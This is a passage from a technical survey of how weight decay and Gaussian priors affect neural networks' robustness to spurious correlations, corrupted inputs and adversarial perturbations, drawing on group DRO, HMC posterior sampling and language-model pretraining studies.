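Under ordinary training, the strong penalty lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 39 points, while average accuracy fell by less than two. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell by 3.3 points, which could be chance, since a similar figure in the same paper has a standard deviation of 3.7 points. Under group DRO, the strong penalty raised worst-group accuracy by 7.7 points on Waterbirds and 45.6 points on CelebA.

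At the default penalty, group DRO gained 17 points on Waterbirds, and strengthening the penalty then added less than that. The paper's text says that group DRO brings no improvement at the default penalty, which is true of CelebA but not of Waterbirds.

### Why the same penalty helps one method and harms the other

At the default λ, the network fits every training example almost perfectly. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, so the average loss and the highest group loss are both close to their minimum, and group DRO has little left to correct. Worst-group accuracy on test data is low because the network does not generalise well from the rare examples it has fitted.

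Under a strong penalty, fitting every example perfectly would raise the penalty by more than it lowers the loss, so training leaves some examples poorly fitted. Suppose that fitting the 56 waterbirds on land would lower their average loss by 2 but raise the penalty by 0.1. These birds are 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, so fitting them would lower the overall average loss by only 0.023. This is less than the added penalty, so ordinary training leaves them misclassified. Group DRO minimizes the loss of the worst group, so if these birds are that group, the full reduction of 2 outweighs the added penalty and training fits them.

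The penalty also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, so a good fit to the rare group carries over to new examples. Under group DRO on Waterbirds, the worst-group gap shrank from 23 points to 13. Sagawa and colleagues reduced the remaining gap by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where C is a tuned constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 and 0.03 for a group of 3,500, so training concentrates on small groups, which the model overfits most. Worst-group accuracy rose to 90.5% on Waterbirds and 87.8% on CelebA, while average accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 93.7%.

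The benefit does not depend on a Gaussian prior, because other ways of preventing a perfect fit work about as well. When training stopped after one pass through the data, group DRO reached 86.0% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, while ordinary training reached 6.7% and 25.0%.

The experiments also do not isolate the effect of λ. Strong penalties made training unstable, so the learning rate was 100 times lower with the strong penalty on Waterbirds and 10 times lower on CelebA. Because ResNet-50 contains batch normalisation, the product of λ and the learning rate sets how far the normalised weights turn per step. This product still rose 100-fold on both data sets, and some of the effect may come from this change in training.

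Stronger penalties did not help BERT, a pretrained language model, decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" were common in contradictions, and the smallest group was sentences that contained such a word but followed from the other sentence. Group DRO without a penalty had a worst-group accuracy of 66.4%. Seven penalty coefficients from 0.01 to 10 gave similar or worse results, but stopping after three passes through the training data raised the accuracy to 77.7%.

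The range of coefficients was probably wide enough. If they were applied as AdamW's weight decay over 20 passes through the data, the smallest would remove about 1% of each weight and the largest nearly all of it. Decay towards zero also removes what pretraining stored in the weights. A penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights would avoid this.

Group DRO does not need exact group labels. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with one for lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. With the strong penalty, group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups.

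### Larger models and the cost of memorising

A simpler way to protect rare groups is reweighting, which multiplies each example's loss by the inverse of its group's share of the data. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found that reweighting works for small models but fails for large ones, even though the larger models had lower average error. On CelebA, they trained a ten-layer residual network at widths from 1 to 96. Worst-group test error was 25.6% for the narrowest network and over 60% for the widest, which fitted all the training data. On Waterbirds, a model with 90 random features had the lowest worst-group error, 26.6%, while no model large enough to fit all the training data got below 42.4%.

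Their explanation is that training favors small weights even when the penalty is close to zero. If a linear model can separate the training data, the L2-penalized solution approaches the maximum-margin classifier as λ goes to zero. This classifier has the direction of the shortest weight vector that classifies every training example correctly with a score of at least 1 in absolute value. Reweighting does not change which vector is shortest, so it does not affect the limit.

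The shortest weight vector tends to memorise few examples. In a model with very many inputs, each example has some random detail that it shares with no other. A weight on that detail corrects the example's score without affecting the others, but it adds to the norm. If the detail has squared length 10, correcting the score by k adds k²/10 to the squared norm.

Now suppose a misleading feature equals the label in 950 examples and its opposite in 50, while the core feature equals the label plus noise of variance 1. With a weight of 1 on the misleading feature, the model has to raise 50 scores from −1 to 1, so the squared norm of its weight vector is 1 + 50 × 4/10 = 21. With the core feature alone, noise leaves many scores below 1, and correcting them brings the squared norm to about 47 even at the best core weight. The solution with the smaller norm therefore uses the misleading feature and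 memorises the 50 exceptions, which doesn't help the model classify new exceptions.

Sagawa and colleagues proved a general version of this comparison. The squared norm a model needs grows with the number of minority examples if it uses the misleading feature, and with the size of the whole training set if it uses the core feature. If the model is large enough, the minority small enough and the misleading feature precise enough, the worst-group error is at least two thirds.

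The argument also suggests discarding majority examples as a remedy. Removing 900 of them at random leaves 50 of each kind. The core feature then needs a squared norm of about 5, and the misleading one at least 10. On CelebA, training on a balanced 3.4% of the data reduced a large network's worst-group error to 15.1%, with an average error of 11.1%. This is better than the best reweighted model on the full data.

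A strong penalty prevents reweighted models from memorising the minority, so it has the opposite effect to a vanishing one. With λ = 0.1, large reweighted models had much lower worst-group error on both photograph collections and on synthetic data. Under ordinary training, the strong penalty did no better than a weak one, and sometimes did worse. Models trained on balanced subsets hardly changed. On CelebA and the synthetic data, a small model still had the lowest worst-group error, so the penalty did not fully make up for excess size.

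### How reliance on a misleading feature changes with λ

Many data sets have no group labels, so *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies ordinary training. Each input has a core part x, which determines the label apart from noise, and a misleading part that is correlated with x. Bombari and Mondelli measure how much a model relies on the misleading part by replacing x with the core part of an unrelated example and computing the covariance between the model's output and the original label. For example, if a truck replaces a boat on a blue background and the output is still closer to "boat", the model relies on the background.

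For linear regression with more examples than input dimensions, they prove that average reliance is zero without a penalty, rises as λ grows, and returns to zero when λ is very large. They also prove that, with enough data and an uncorrelated core part of equal variance in all directions, reliance is still rising at the λ that gives the lowest test loss. In their experiments on Gaussian data and on coloured handwritten digits, test loss fell around λ = 0.1 while reliance rose.

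The misleading feature improves predictions as long as it correlates with the label in the test data as it did in training. Tuning λ on held-out data from the training distribution therefore tends to select a value that increases the network's reliance on that feature.

The return to zero at large λ is less reassuring than it seems, as the two-feature example shows when both features take the values ±1 and still agree 95% of the time.

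| λ | Core weight | Misleading weight | Misleading weight as a share of core weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 31% |
| 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 63% |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 76% |
| 10 | 0.085 | 0.075 | 88% |

The misleading weight peaks at λ = 0.44 and then falls, but only because all outputs shrink. Its ratio to the core weight keeps rising, and a classifier's predictions depend only on that ratio. Bombari and Mondelli likewise attribute the fall to the model's small output.

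Scale also matters in their theory. Reliance on the misleading part tends to be higher when that part varies mostly along a few directions, as a uniform blue background does. In an experiment with boats and trucks from CIFAR-10, they flattened the variation of the background so that no direction dominated, and reliance fell.

Removing weight decay would not solve the problem in a neural network. A two-layer network in their experiments relied on the misleading feature even with λ close to zero. They explain this with a random-features model, a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. When it is very wide, its predictions approach those of linear regression with a penalty of

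$$\tilde\lambda=\frac{2d}{\mu_1^2}\left(\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{n}+\frac{\lambda}{p}\right),$$

where 2d is the number of inputs, n the number of examples and p the number of hidden units. The constants μ₁ and μ̃ measure the linear and nonlinear parts of the activation function. The term with n remains when λ is zero, so the model behaves as if it had a penalty that nobody added. With 800 inputs, 2,000 examples and a tanh activation, this built-in penalty is about 0.05, enough to cause measurable reliance. With a nearly linear activation it is about 0.005, and reliance almost disappears.

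The proofs concern squared error and do not cover networks that learn their own features. They still show that a Gaussian prior does not always protect against misleading features, because the prior creates reliance on them even in a simple linear model where the core part determines the label.

### Telling the network what to ignore

Another approach marks the irrelevant parts of each training input, such as the background, and penalises the network for responding to them. A 2017 method called "right for the right reasons" minimises

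$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\rho\,\lVert m\odot\nabla_x f(x)\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The mask m is 1 for irrelevant inputs and 0 for relevant ones, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so the middle term penalises only slopes with respect to irrelevant inputs, with strength set by ρ. Unlike weight decay, this term treats different input directions differently.

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, tested such methods on DecoyMNIST, which contains handwritten digits with a small grey patch in one corner. The patch's shade indicates the digit in training but is unrelated to it in testing. Worst-group accuracy was 22.4% with ordinary training, 85.4% with the 2017 method and 94.7% with their own variant, Cert-R4. The 2017 method penalises the slope only at the training image, whereas Cert-R4 uses an upper bound to keep the slope small for every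 permitted change to the masked region.

Ghitu and colleagues then varied both the decay coefficient and the share of training images with masks. For most methods on DecoyMNIST, accuracy fell when the coefficient moved away from its tuned value, but hardly depended on how many images had masks. They infer that weight decay may have been the main source of robustness in earlier methods, or at least indispensable to them. Cert-R4 did equally well with any coefficient, including zero, but failed without masks. On DecoyDERM, a similar set of skin images with larger patches, the share of images with masks mattered somewhat more, and the decay coefficient remained critical.

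The scale of the misleading feature may explain why these results seem to contradict the two-feature example. Ten shades have to fit between black and white, so neighbouring shades can differ by at most a ninth of the range. Telling them apart from a small patch requires a steep function and hence large weights. The digit covers many pixels, so weight decay favours it. The networks also had no normalisation layers, so decay could limit their slopes directly.

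Ghitu and colleagues regard weight decay as a blunt tool because it shrinks the network's response to useful features as well as irrelevant ones. If researchers compare guidance methods without tuning the decay coefficient, or tune it for only one method, the differences they find may come from the coefficient instead of the methods.

### Which rule does a small transformer learn?

Sometimes the training data fit several rules equally well, and only shifted data show which one a network learned. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, created such a case with strings of parentheses. Every training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a network could classify all of them correctly by checking the nesting or by counting. The shifted test strings had equal numbers of each in an improper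 order, such as ")(", which the counting rule accepts and the nesting rule rejects.

They trained 270 transformers with one to three layers and weight decay coefficients of 0, 0.001 or 0.01. All reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings from the training distribution. All 60 one-layer models with weight decay learned to count. Of the 30 without it, 18 instead accepted any shifted string that began with an opening parenthesis.

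Those 18 models scored about 55% on the shifted data, because the nesting rule required rejecting every string and about 55% of the strings began with a closing parenthesis. Decay made the one-layer models more consistent, but they scored close to zero. Li and colleagues say that without regularisation such features lower performance on shifted data, but by their own scoring the cruder rule did better.

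The cruder rule is useful early in training, when it classifies three quarters of the strings correctly. Many one-layer models behaved similarly for part of training. Li and colleagues suggest that this mechanism remains after the network has learned to count, that it is suppressed on familiar strings but active on unfamiliar ones, and that weight decay removes it.

Decay favoured counting in one-layer and three-layer models, but two-layer models with decay followed the nesting rule more reliably. Which rule needs the smallest weights seems to depend on the architecture, so even in a task this small, the decay coefficient alone was not enough to predict behaviour on shifted data.

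## Sampling the full posterior under the same Gaussian prior

Training with weight decay finds the peak of the posterior. If its protection came from the Gaussian prior itself, a Bayesian model average under the same prior should also provide it. Two papers from 2021 tested this with a very accurate sampling method. The average did better than weight decay on clean images but much worse on many corrupted ones.

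### How Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws weights

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the weights as the position of a particle rolling over a landscape. The landscape's height, U, is the negative log posterior, which training with weight decay also minimises. HMC gives each weight a random momentum from a standard normal distribution, lets the particle roll for a set time, and records the weights at the end of that time. It then starts again with new momentum, so the particle never settles at the bottom.

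A computer can follow the motion only in small steps, each of which needs the gradient over the whole training set. To correct for the errors, HMC compares the total energy H, which is U plus half the squared length of the momentum, before and after the roll. It accepts the new weights with probability

$$\min\big(1,\;e^{H_{\text{before}}-H_{\text{after}}}\big)$$

and otherwise keeps the old ones. Given enough time, the recorded weights are samples from the posterior.

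In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) applied HMC to a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. They ran each trajectory for a time of πσ/2, where σ is the prior's standard deviation. With a prior variance of 1/5 and a step size of 0.00001, each sample took 70,248 gradient computations and about an hour on 512 of Google's TPU chips. The 720 samples they kept took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data.

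Nobody can prove that such a sampler has reached the whole posterior. Separate runs agreed closely on about 91% of the predicted probabilities for test images, but some weights still differed.

### Better on clean images, worse on corrupted ones

The table compares the HMC average with a single network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with weight decay, and with two averaging methods that need less compute than HMC. The deep ensemble averages the predictions of 50 separately trained networks. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds random noise to ordinary training steps and keeps many of the resulting weight settings.

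| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C, average |
|---|---|---|
| HMC average | 89.64% | 70.91% |
| Single network, SGD | 83.44% | 71.04% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.49% | 76.99% |
| SGLD | 89.32% | 78.80% |

Corruption lowered the HMC average's accuracy by 19 percentage points and the single network's by 12, which eliminated the average's lead. At high corruption strengths, the single network was more accurate. On the most heavily pixelated images, the HMC average had 44% accuracy and the MAP estimate had 69%, although the average was more than five points better on clean images.

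The size of this gap may depend on the training run. In *Robustness to Corruption in Pre-trained Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wang and Aitchison (2022) trained the single network with five random seeds. Its average accuracy on corrupted images was lower than in the published curves, which they believe came from one seed. Izmailov and colleagues also tuned the prior separately for each method, using a variance of 1/5 for HMC and the equivalent of 1/10 for SGD.

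The better results of the deep ensemble and SGLD do not show that sampling the posterior makes networks robust to corruption. A more elaborate variant of SGLD matched HMC's predictions on 80.9% of corrupted images, compared with 78.0% for plain SGLD, but its accuracy was lower, at 76.4%. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the earlier successes of Bayesian methods on corrupted data may have been a sign that those methods approximated the posterior poorly.

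In their second paper, on covariate shift, Izmailov and colleagues used smaller networks and gave the MAP estimate and the HMC average the same prior, with a variance of 1/100. For the 60,000 MNIST training images, this corresponds to λ = 0.0017. The next table gives the accuracy of a fully connected network with two hidden layers, trained on clean digits. The middle column shows mean-field variational inference, the modern form of Hinton and van Camp's scheme, which gives each weight its own mean and variance.

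| Test images | MAP estimate | Mean-field | HMC average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Changed scale | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Edges only | 68.0% | 70.0% | 63.3% |

The HMC average was far worse than the MAP estimate under noise and brightening, but about level with it on stripes. Domain shifts also gave mixed results. A convolutional network trained on MNIST and tested on house numbers did almost 20 points worse with HMC than with the MAP estimate. In the shift from CIFAR-10 to STL-10, the HMC average beat the MAP estimate but fell well short of a deep ensemble.

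All these networks are small by current standards because HMC takes so much computation. Running it on even the small convolutional network took hours on eight processors. The residual network, which is deeper, had the same weakness to noise and blur, so Izmailov and colleagues expect their explanation to apply to deeper models.

### Weights that the training data leave undetermined

In MNIST, some pixels near the border are black in every training image, so the weights on them don't affect the training loss. The posterior of such a weight is therefore the same as its prior.

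The MAP estimate sets such a weight to zero, where the Gaussian density is highest. In HMC, the particle instead oscillates along that axis like a mass on a spring, with a period of 2πσ, because no loss acts on the weight. A trajectory of length πσ/2 covers a quarter of a period, after which the weight equals σ times the starting momentum. That momentum is drawn from a standard normal distribution, so the new weight is a fresh draw from the prior.

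This does no harm as long as the pixel stays black. But suppose a hidden unit has 100 such pixels among its inputs, the prior standard deviation is 0.1, and noise with a standard deviation of 3 reaches these pixels at test time. The unit's weighted sum then typically changes by 0.1 × 3 × √100 = 3, whereas with the MAP weights it doesn't change.

Images of the first-layer weights are consistent with this explanation. Izmailov and colleagues found that the MAP solution's weights had clear structure and were near zero at the border, while those of a posterior sample looked like noise. They also proved that if a pixel that was black in every training image becomes bright enough, a sampled ReLU network's predicted class generally stops depending on the rest of the image.

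Averaging many HMC samples makes up for the weakness of individual samples on clean MNIST digits, but not on noisy ones. In the earlier noise experiment, with a noise standard deviation of 3, an SGD network was nearly 60% accurate and an individual HMC sample only about 20%, and the average of many samples was still less accurate than the SGD network.

### Any linear dependence among the inputs

Black pixels are the simplest case of a more general problem. Suppose two pixels always have the same value, and a hidden unit gives them weights a and b. The training data determine only the sum a + b. The penalty is smallest when a = b, so the MAP estimate splits the sum equally. In posterior samples, the difference a − b still follows the prior, so its standard deviation is 0.14 if each weight's prior standard deviation is 0.1. Noise that raises one pixel by 1 and lowers the other by 1 changes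 the unit's weighted sum by a − b, which is zero for the MAP estimate.

The enlarged digits that Galloway and colleagues used had this structure, and weight decay probably helped partly by shrinking such differences. Sampling from the posterior would not shrink them.

In general, suppose every training input satisfies

$$c_1x_1+c_2x_2+\dots+c_mx_m=c_0$$

for some fixed numbers c, scaled so that their squares sum to 1. Izmailov and colleagues prove that the corresponding combination of a unit's first-layer weights and bias keeps its prior distribution, N(0, σ²), while the MAP estimate sets it to zero. Any change that moves an input off this plane affects the Bayesian average but not the MAP estimate.

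They checked the theorem on MNIST by measuring the weights along the directions in which the training images vary most and least. Along the least variable directions, the HMC weights had almost exactly the prior's spread and the MAP weights were close to zero. Noise added along the 50 least variable directions hurt the HMC average and hardly affected the MAP estimate. Along the 50 most variable directions, the two were about equally robust.

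A convolutional layer applies the same small filter across the whole image, so no weight is specific to a border pixel. The linear dependences that matter are therefore those among pixels within each patch the filter covers. Shifting a digit sideways changes these patches little, and the Bayesian convolutional network performed well on shifted digits. Gaussian noise adds variation in every direction, which breaks all the dependences.

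Very small training sets should cause the same problem even without corruption, because 50 images can vary along at most 49 of the 784 directions. With 50 training digits, the MAP estimate reached 66.4% accuracy on ordinary test digits and the HMC average reached 53.4%. With 1,000, they reached 90.2% and 90.3%. Apparently 1,000 digits are enough to determine which directions vary in the test set.

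The same reasoning explains why cruder Bayesian methods are more robust. A deep ensemble averages several MAP estimates, all of which ignore the unused directions. Mean-field inference treats weights as independent, so it cannot hold a + b fixed while leaving a − b free. It has to narrow the distributions of both weights, which also narrows the distribution of a − b. For a pixel that is always black in training, however, mean-field inference can match the prior exactly, so it is still vulnerable to changes in that pixel.

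### Why linear models escape

The problem needs a model that is nonlinear in its weights. In linear regression with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, the average prediction over the posterior is the prediction at the MAP estimate. If a test input moves by a vector v in a direction the training data never used, each sampled model's prediction changes by

$$w\cdot v\;\sim\;\mathcal N\big(0,\;\sigma^2\lVert v\rVert^2\big).$$

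With σ = 0.1 and a shift of length 10, individual predictions typically move by 1, half up and half down. The mean doesn't change and only the uncertainty grows, which is a reasonable response to an unfamiliar input.

A ReLU breaks this symmetry. For example, a hidden unit whose weighted sum is −1 outputs zero. Adding the noise from the border-pixel example, which has a standard deviation of 3, makes the sum positive in some posterior samples. The ReLU passes positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so the unit's average output over the posterior rises from 0 to 0.76. Later layers then receive signals that never occurred in training.

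### Weight decay or small starting weights?

Izmailov and colleagues tested whether weight decay protects ordinary networks here by driving unused weights to zero. They trained networks on MNIST with L2 penalties of 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 and measured accuracy on corrupted digits. The penalty helped on some corruptions, including Gaussian noise, but networks trained without it were still competitive with reasonably regularised ones.

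They attribute this to the starting weights. The loss has no gradient with respect to the weight on an always-black pixel, so without decay that weight keeps its starting value. He initialisation, a common scheme, starts the weights of a layer with 784 inputs at a typical size of 0.05, half that of the prior in these experiments (0.1).

A second sweep supports this explanation. It used no penalty and drew the starting weights of a fully connected network uniformly between −b and b, for b = 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. On most corruptions, smaller starting weights gave better accuracy. Small unused weights protect the network, and either decay or small starting weights can produce them. Decay should matter most when the starting weights are large, but the two sweeps varied one setting at a time, so they did not test this.

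One result fits less well. Networks trained with L-BFGS, an algorithm that estimates curvature from past gradients, performed poorly on corrupted inputs. Izmailov and colleagues suspected that the lack of a penalty was the cause, but adding one to the loss did not help.

### Changing the prior

A narrower Gaussian would make the unused weights smaller, but it would also shrink the weights needed to fit the data. In their noise experiments, Izmailov and colleagues could not close the gap to SGD by varying the prior's width. Heavy-tailed priors such as the Laplace did not solve the problem either, because the weight on a black pixel is a random draw from the prior, whatever the prior's shape.

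Lowering the posterior's temperature worked better against noise. A "cold" posterior raises the whole density to a power,

$$p_T(w\mid D)\;\propto\;\big(p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T},\qquad T<1 .$$

With a Gaussian prior, sampling at temperature T is equivalent to multiplying the prior variance by T and counting every training example 1/T times. At T = 0.001, the unused weights become about 32 times smaller, while the stronger influence of the data keeps the useful weights in place. HMC at this temperature was about as robust to noise on MNIST as SGD. As T approaches zero, the samples gather at the MAP estimate, so lowering the temperature improves robustness by excluding most of the posterior. In the later experiments, a temperature of 0.01 improved robustness to some kinds of noise, reduced it for brightness changes and stripes, and did not significantly improve it on average.

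A more direct remedy is to narrow the prior only where the training inputs do not vary. Izmailov and colleagues call their version EmpCov, for empirical covariance. Along each principal direction of the training inputs, the variance of the first-layer weights is

$$a\,v_i+\varepsilon,$$

where vᵢ is the variance of the inputs in that direction, a sets the overall scale and ε is a small constant. If ε is 0.0001, the weight on an always-black pixel has a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 0.1. The prior looks at the training images but not at their labels. For convolutional layers it uses the variation within patches.

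With EmpCov, HMC became competitive with deep ensembles for the fully connected network on MNIST and the convolutional network on CIFAR-10. For the convolutional network on MNIST, accuracy rose from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise, which sets random pixels to black or white. But EmpCov helped little with brightness or fog, and it slightly worsened the result on stripes. On CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, the HMC average remained less accurate than the MAP estimate.

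Brightness and fog instead do damage by raising the average pixel value, by 1.44 and 0.89 standard deviations respectively. This changes a filter's output in proportion to the sum of its weights, as it does a linear score. The sum of 25 weights, each with a prior standard deviation of 0.1, has a standard deviation of 0.5, so brightening typically shifts the output of a 25-weight filter by 0.72 at every position. If the shift is downwards, the following ReLU may output zero across the whole image.

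Izmailov and colleagues therefore proposed a second prior, SumFilter, which keeps the Gaussian on the weights and adds a Laplace prior that pulls the sum of the weights in each first-layer filter towards zero. It greatly improved accuracy on brightened and foggy digits. With SumFilter, the convolutional network matched or beat the MAP estimate on all the MNIST-C corruptions except impulse noise and edges-only images. SumFilter did not help under added Gaussian noise, and in a fully connected network it helped only with brightness and fog. Each prior helps with the kind of shift it was designed for, so someone who doesn't know what shift to expect has little basis for choosing a prior.

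On a version of MNIST in which ten pixels gave away the label during training but not at test time, a convolutional network scored 48.6% with the MAP estimate, 64.3% with the Bayesian average under the Gaussian prior and 73.0% as a deep ensemble. The full posterior was therefore more robust than its peak. Switching to the EmpCov prior raised the Bayesian average only to 64.4%, and for the fully connected network it lowered accuracy from 90.8% to 87.0%. The misleading pixels vary a great deal in the training data, so EmpCov allows them large weights.

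### Correcting the inputs instead of the prior

Wang and Aitchison left the prior alone and changed what the trained network receives. Their method, ShiftMatch, takes the activations H at each layer for a batch of test images and gives them the mean and covariance they had on the training images:

$$\tilde H_{\text{test}}\;C_{\text{test}}^{-1/2}\;C_{\text{train}}^{1/2}+M_{\text{train}} .$$

The tilde means the test mean has been subtracted, the C's are covariance matrices, and M is the training mean. With a single feature, ShiftMatch divides by the test standard deviation and multiplies by the training standard deviation. If a feature has a standard deviation of 0.01 in training and 3 under corruption, it shrinks the feature's variation 300-fold, so the random weights attached to that feature have almost no variation to amplify.

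The formula leaves the training images unchanged, so the posterior stays the same. Wang and Aitchison could therefore reuse the HMC samples from the CIFAR-10 experiment, which had taken a lot of computation to produce. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy two corrections added at the highest corruption strength. The simpler correction matches only the mean and variance of each channel, as batch normalisation does when left on during testing.

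| Method | Matching means and variances | ShiftMatch |
|---|---|---|
| Single network, SGD | 8.2 | 13.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 10.6 | 12.4 |
| HMC average | 21.9 | 24.6 |

HMC gained about twice as much as the ensemble and ended up at about the same accuracy, as we would expect if the random unused weights had caused HMC's deficit. Correcting only the input layer worked much worse than correcting every layer. Hidden layers can also have unused directions, for instance when a unit outputs zero for every training image, and a prior on the first layer does not constrain them.

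Both corrections need a batch of test images with similar corruption, which the uncorrected methods and EmpCov do not use. The gains were smaller when half the batch was clean. ShiftMatch can remove a uniform blur exactly, given enough images, but it did poorly on shifted digits. It outperformed EmpCov overall on MNIST-C, though it had the advantage of using information from the test batch.

### Do Bayesian networks resist gradient-based attacks?

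Some theoretical work on adversarial perturbations supports the opposite conclusion about posterior averaging. In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, Carbone, Wicker and colleagues (2020) proved that Bayesian networks resist such attacks in the limit of very large networks and datasets. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) describe the mechanism in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*. Images occupy only a thin, curved surface within the space of all possible inputs. Under certain assumptions about that surface, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input averages to zero over the posterior. Each sampled network may still be easy to fool, but the samples' gradients point in different directions and cancel, so the average gradient gives an attacker no direction to follow.

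This seems to contradict the results on corruption, since directions that the training data never used now appear to protect the network. The size of the change can reconcile the two results, because changes in unused directions nearly cancel across the posterior only when they are small. In the ReLU example, a noise contribution with a standard deviation of 3 raised the unit's average output from 0 to 0.76, but one with a standard deviation of 0.3 raises it by only about 0.00003. Adversarial perturbations are usually much smaller than the changes in corruption tests, as Izmailov and colleagues also point out.

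A zero average gradient does not guarantee robustness. It can keep an attack from finding a harmful perturbation that exists, much as very large scores can make PGD fail. Bortolussi and colleagues therefore also tried attacks that use no gradients, and report that Bayesian networks were still substantially more robust than ordinary ones, which makes gradient masking less likely to be the whole explanation. However, their guarantee holds only in the limit and under their assumptions about the data, and a finite network trained on finite data need not meet either condition. Researchers have continued to study the robustness of Bayesian networks under attack, as in *Attacking Bayes* (2024).

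## Evidence from large pretrained models

Developers pretrain a large language or vision model on a very large, general collection of text or images, then fine-tune it for a particular purpose with much less data. Researchers have studied how weight decay affects pretraining loss and fine-tuning results, but they have hardly tested whether it makes large models robust to perturbed or shifted inputs.

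### Weight decay in pretraining

Language models usually train with AdamW and a decay coefficient of 0.1. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) asked in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* whether that value suits a model that will later be fine-tuned. They pretrained models of two open designs, Llama-2 and OLMo-2, with different coefficients and otherwise identical settings, then fine-tuned each model on a task and tested it on the same task. The last column of the table refers to the average over six tasks in which the model writes out its reasoning.

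| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Best λ for validation loss | Best λ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The weight decay coefficient λ that gave the best results after fine-tuning was always above 0.1. Pretraining usually aims for a low validation loss, the loss on held-out text. For the OLMo-2 model with the longest training, raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 increased this loss from 2.609 to 2.706 but noticeably improved results after fine-tuning. The increase means that the model gave the correct next token about 9% less probability on average. A coefficient of 10 badly damaged pretraining.

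Han and colleagues looked for explanations inside the models. With stronger decay, a simple linear classifier could read the topic or sentiment of a text more accurately from the model's activations, and the gap between training and validation loss was smaller. Stronger decay also simplified attention, the part of a transformer that compares tokens with one another. Attention uses the product of two weight matrices, and an L2 penalty on two factors A and B acts on their product W as

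$$\min_{AB=W}\ \tfrac12\big(\lVert A\rVert_F^2+\lVert B\rVert_F^2\big)=\sum_i\sigma_i(W),$$

where the σᵢ are the singular values of W. This is the matrix version of the single weight w = ab, for which the penalty became |w|. It tends to push small singular values to zero, so the product responds to fewer directions. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, a coefficient of 1.0 roughly halved the number of directions in the matrix that compares tokens, while 0.1 left nearly all of them. Han and colleagues conjecture that this keeps the model from fitting noise in the pretraining text.

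These experiments measure how well a model learns from new data, not how robust it is. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to the new task before testing. In a robustness test, the weights stay fixed and the inputs change, so a model that adapts easily could still fail.

A model trained on plenty of text may not need weight decay to reach a good loss. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared 1-billion-parameter models with and without weight decay. Some were autoregressive models, which predict the next token, and others were diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens. When the models were trained on 96 billion tokens for one pass, neither kind benefited from decay, and both converged faster without it. When they were trained on 1 billion tokens for 96 passes, removing decay severely worsened the autoregressive models' validation loss and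 their scores on the HellaSwag and MMLU benchmarks. Removing decay hurt the diffusion models much less, although they too finished with better scores when decay was on.

The result for a single pass may be consistent with the table above, even though the best coefficients for validation loss there were mostly between 0.5 and 1.0. Han and colleagues also found that coefficients below 0.1 hardly affected the loss, so if Ni and colleagues used about 0.1 or less, they would have seen little difference from using no decay. Ni and colleagues still advise keeping decay, because the weights grew without it in every run. Large weights can produce large scores, which bfloat16 rounds coarsely. Between 128 and 256, it can represent only whole numbers.

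Two other studies changed when decay acts. Apte tested scaled decay, which lowers the coefficient along with the learning rate, on models with 72 to 930 million parameters and a peak coefficient of 0.1. At the peak learning rate of 0.0048, ordinary and scaled decay both remove 0.048% of a weight per step. By the end of training, the learning rate has fallen to a tenth of its peak, so ordinary decay removes a tenth as much per step and scaled decay a hundredth. Under ordinary decay, the weights kept shrinking for most of the run because the updates that balance the decay became smaller, whereas under scaled decay their size settled at a roughly constant value. Scaled decay also saved training steps, about 30% for the largest model, and the saving generally grew with model size.

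Chen and colleagues apply weight decay to a weight only when the optimiser's own step already moves that weight towards zero. This rule doesn't shift the minimum of the original loss, so it does not impose a Gaussian prior on the solution. Language models with 338 million to 2 billion parameters reached a lower final loss with this rule than with ordinary weight decay.

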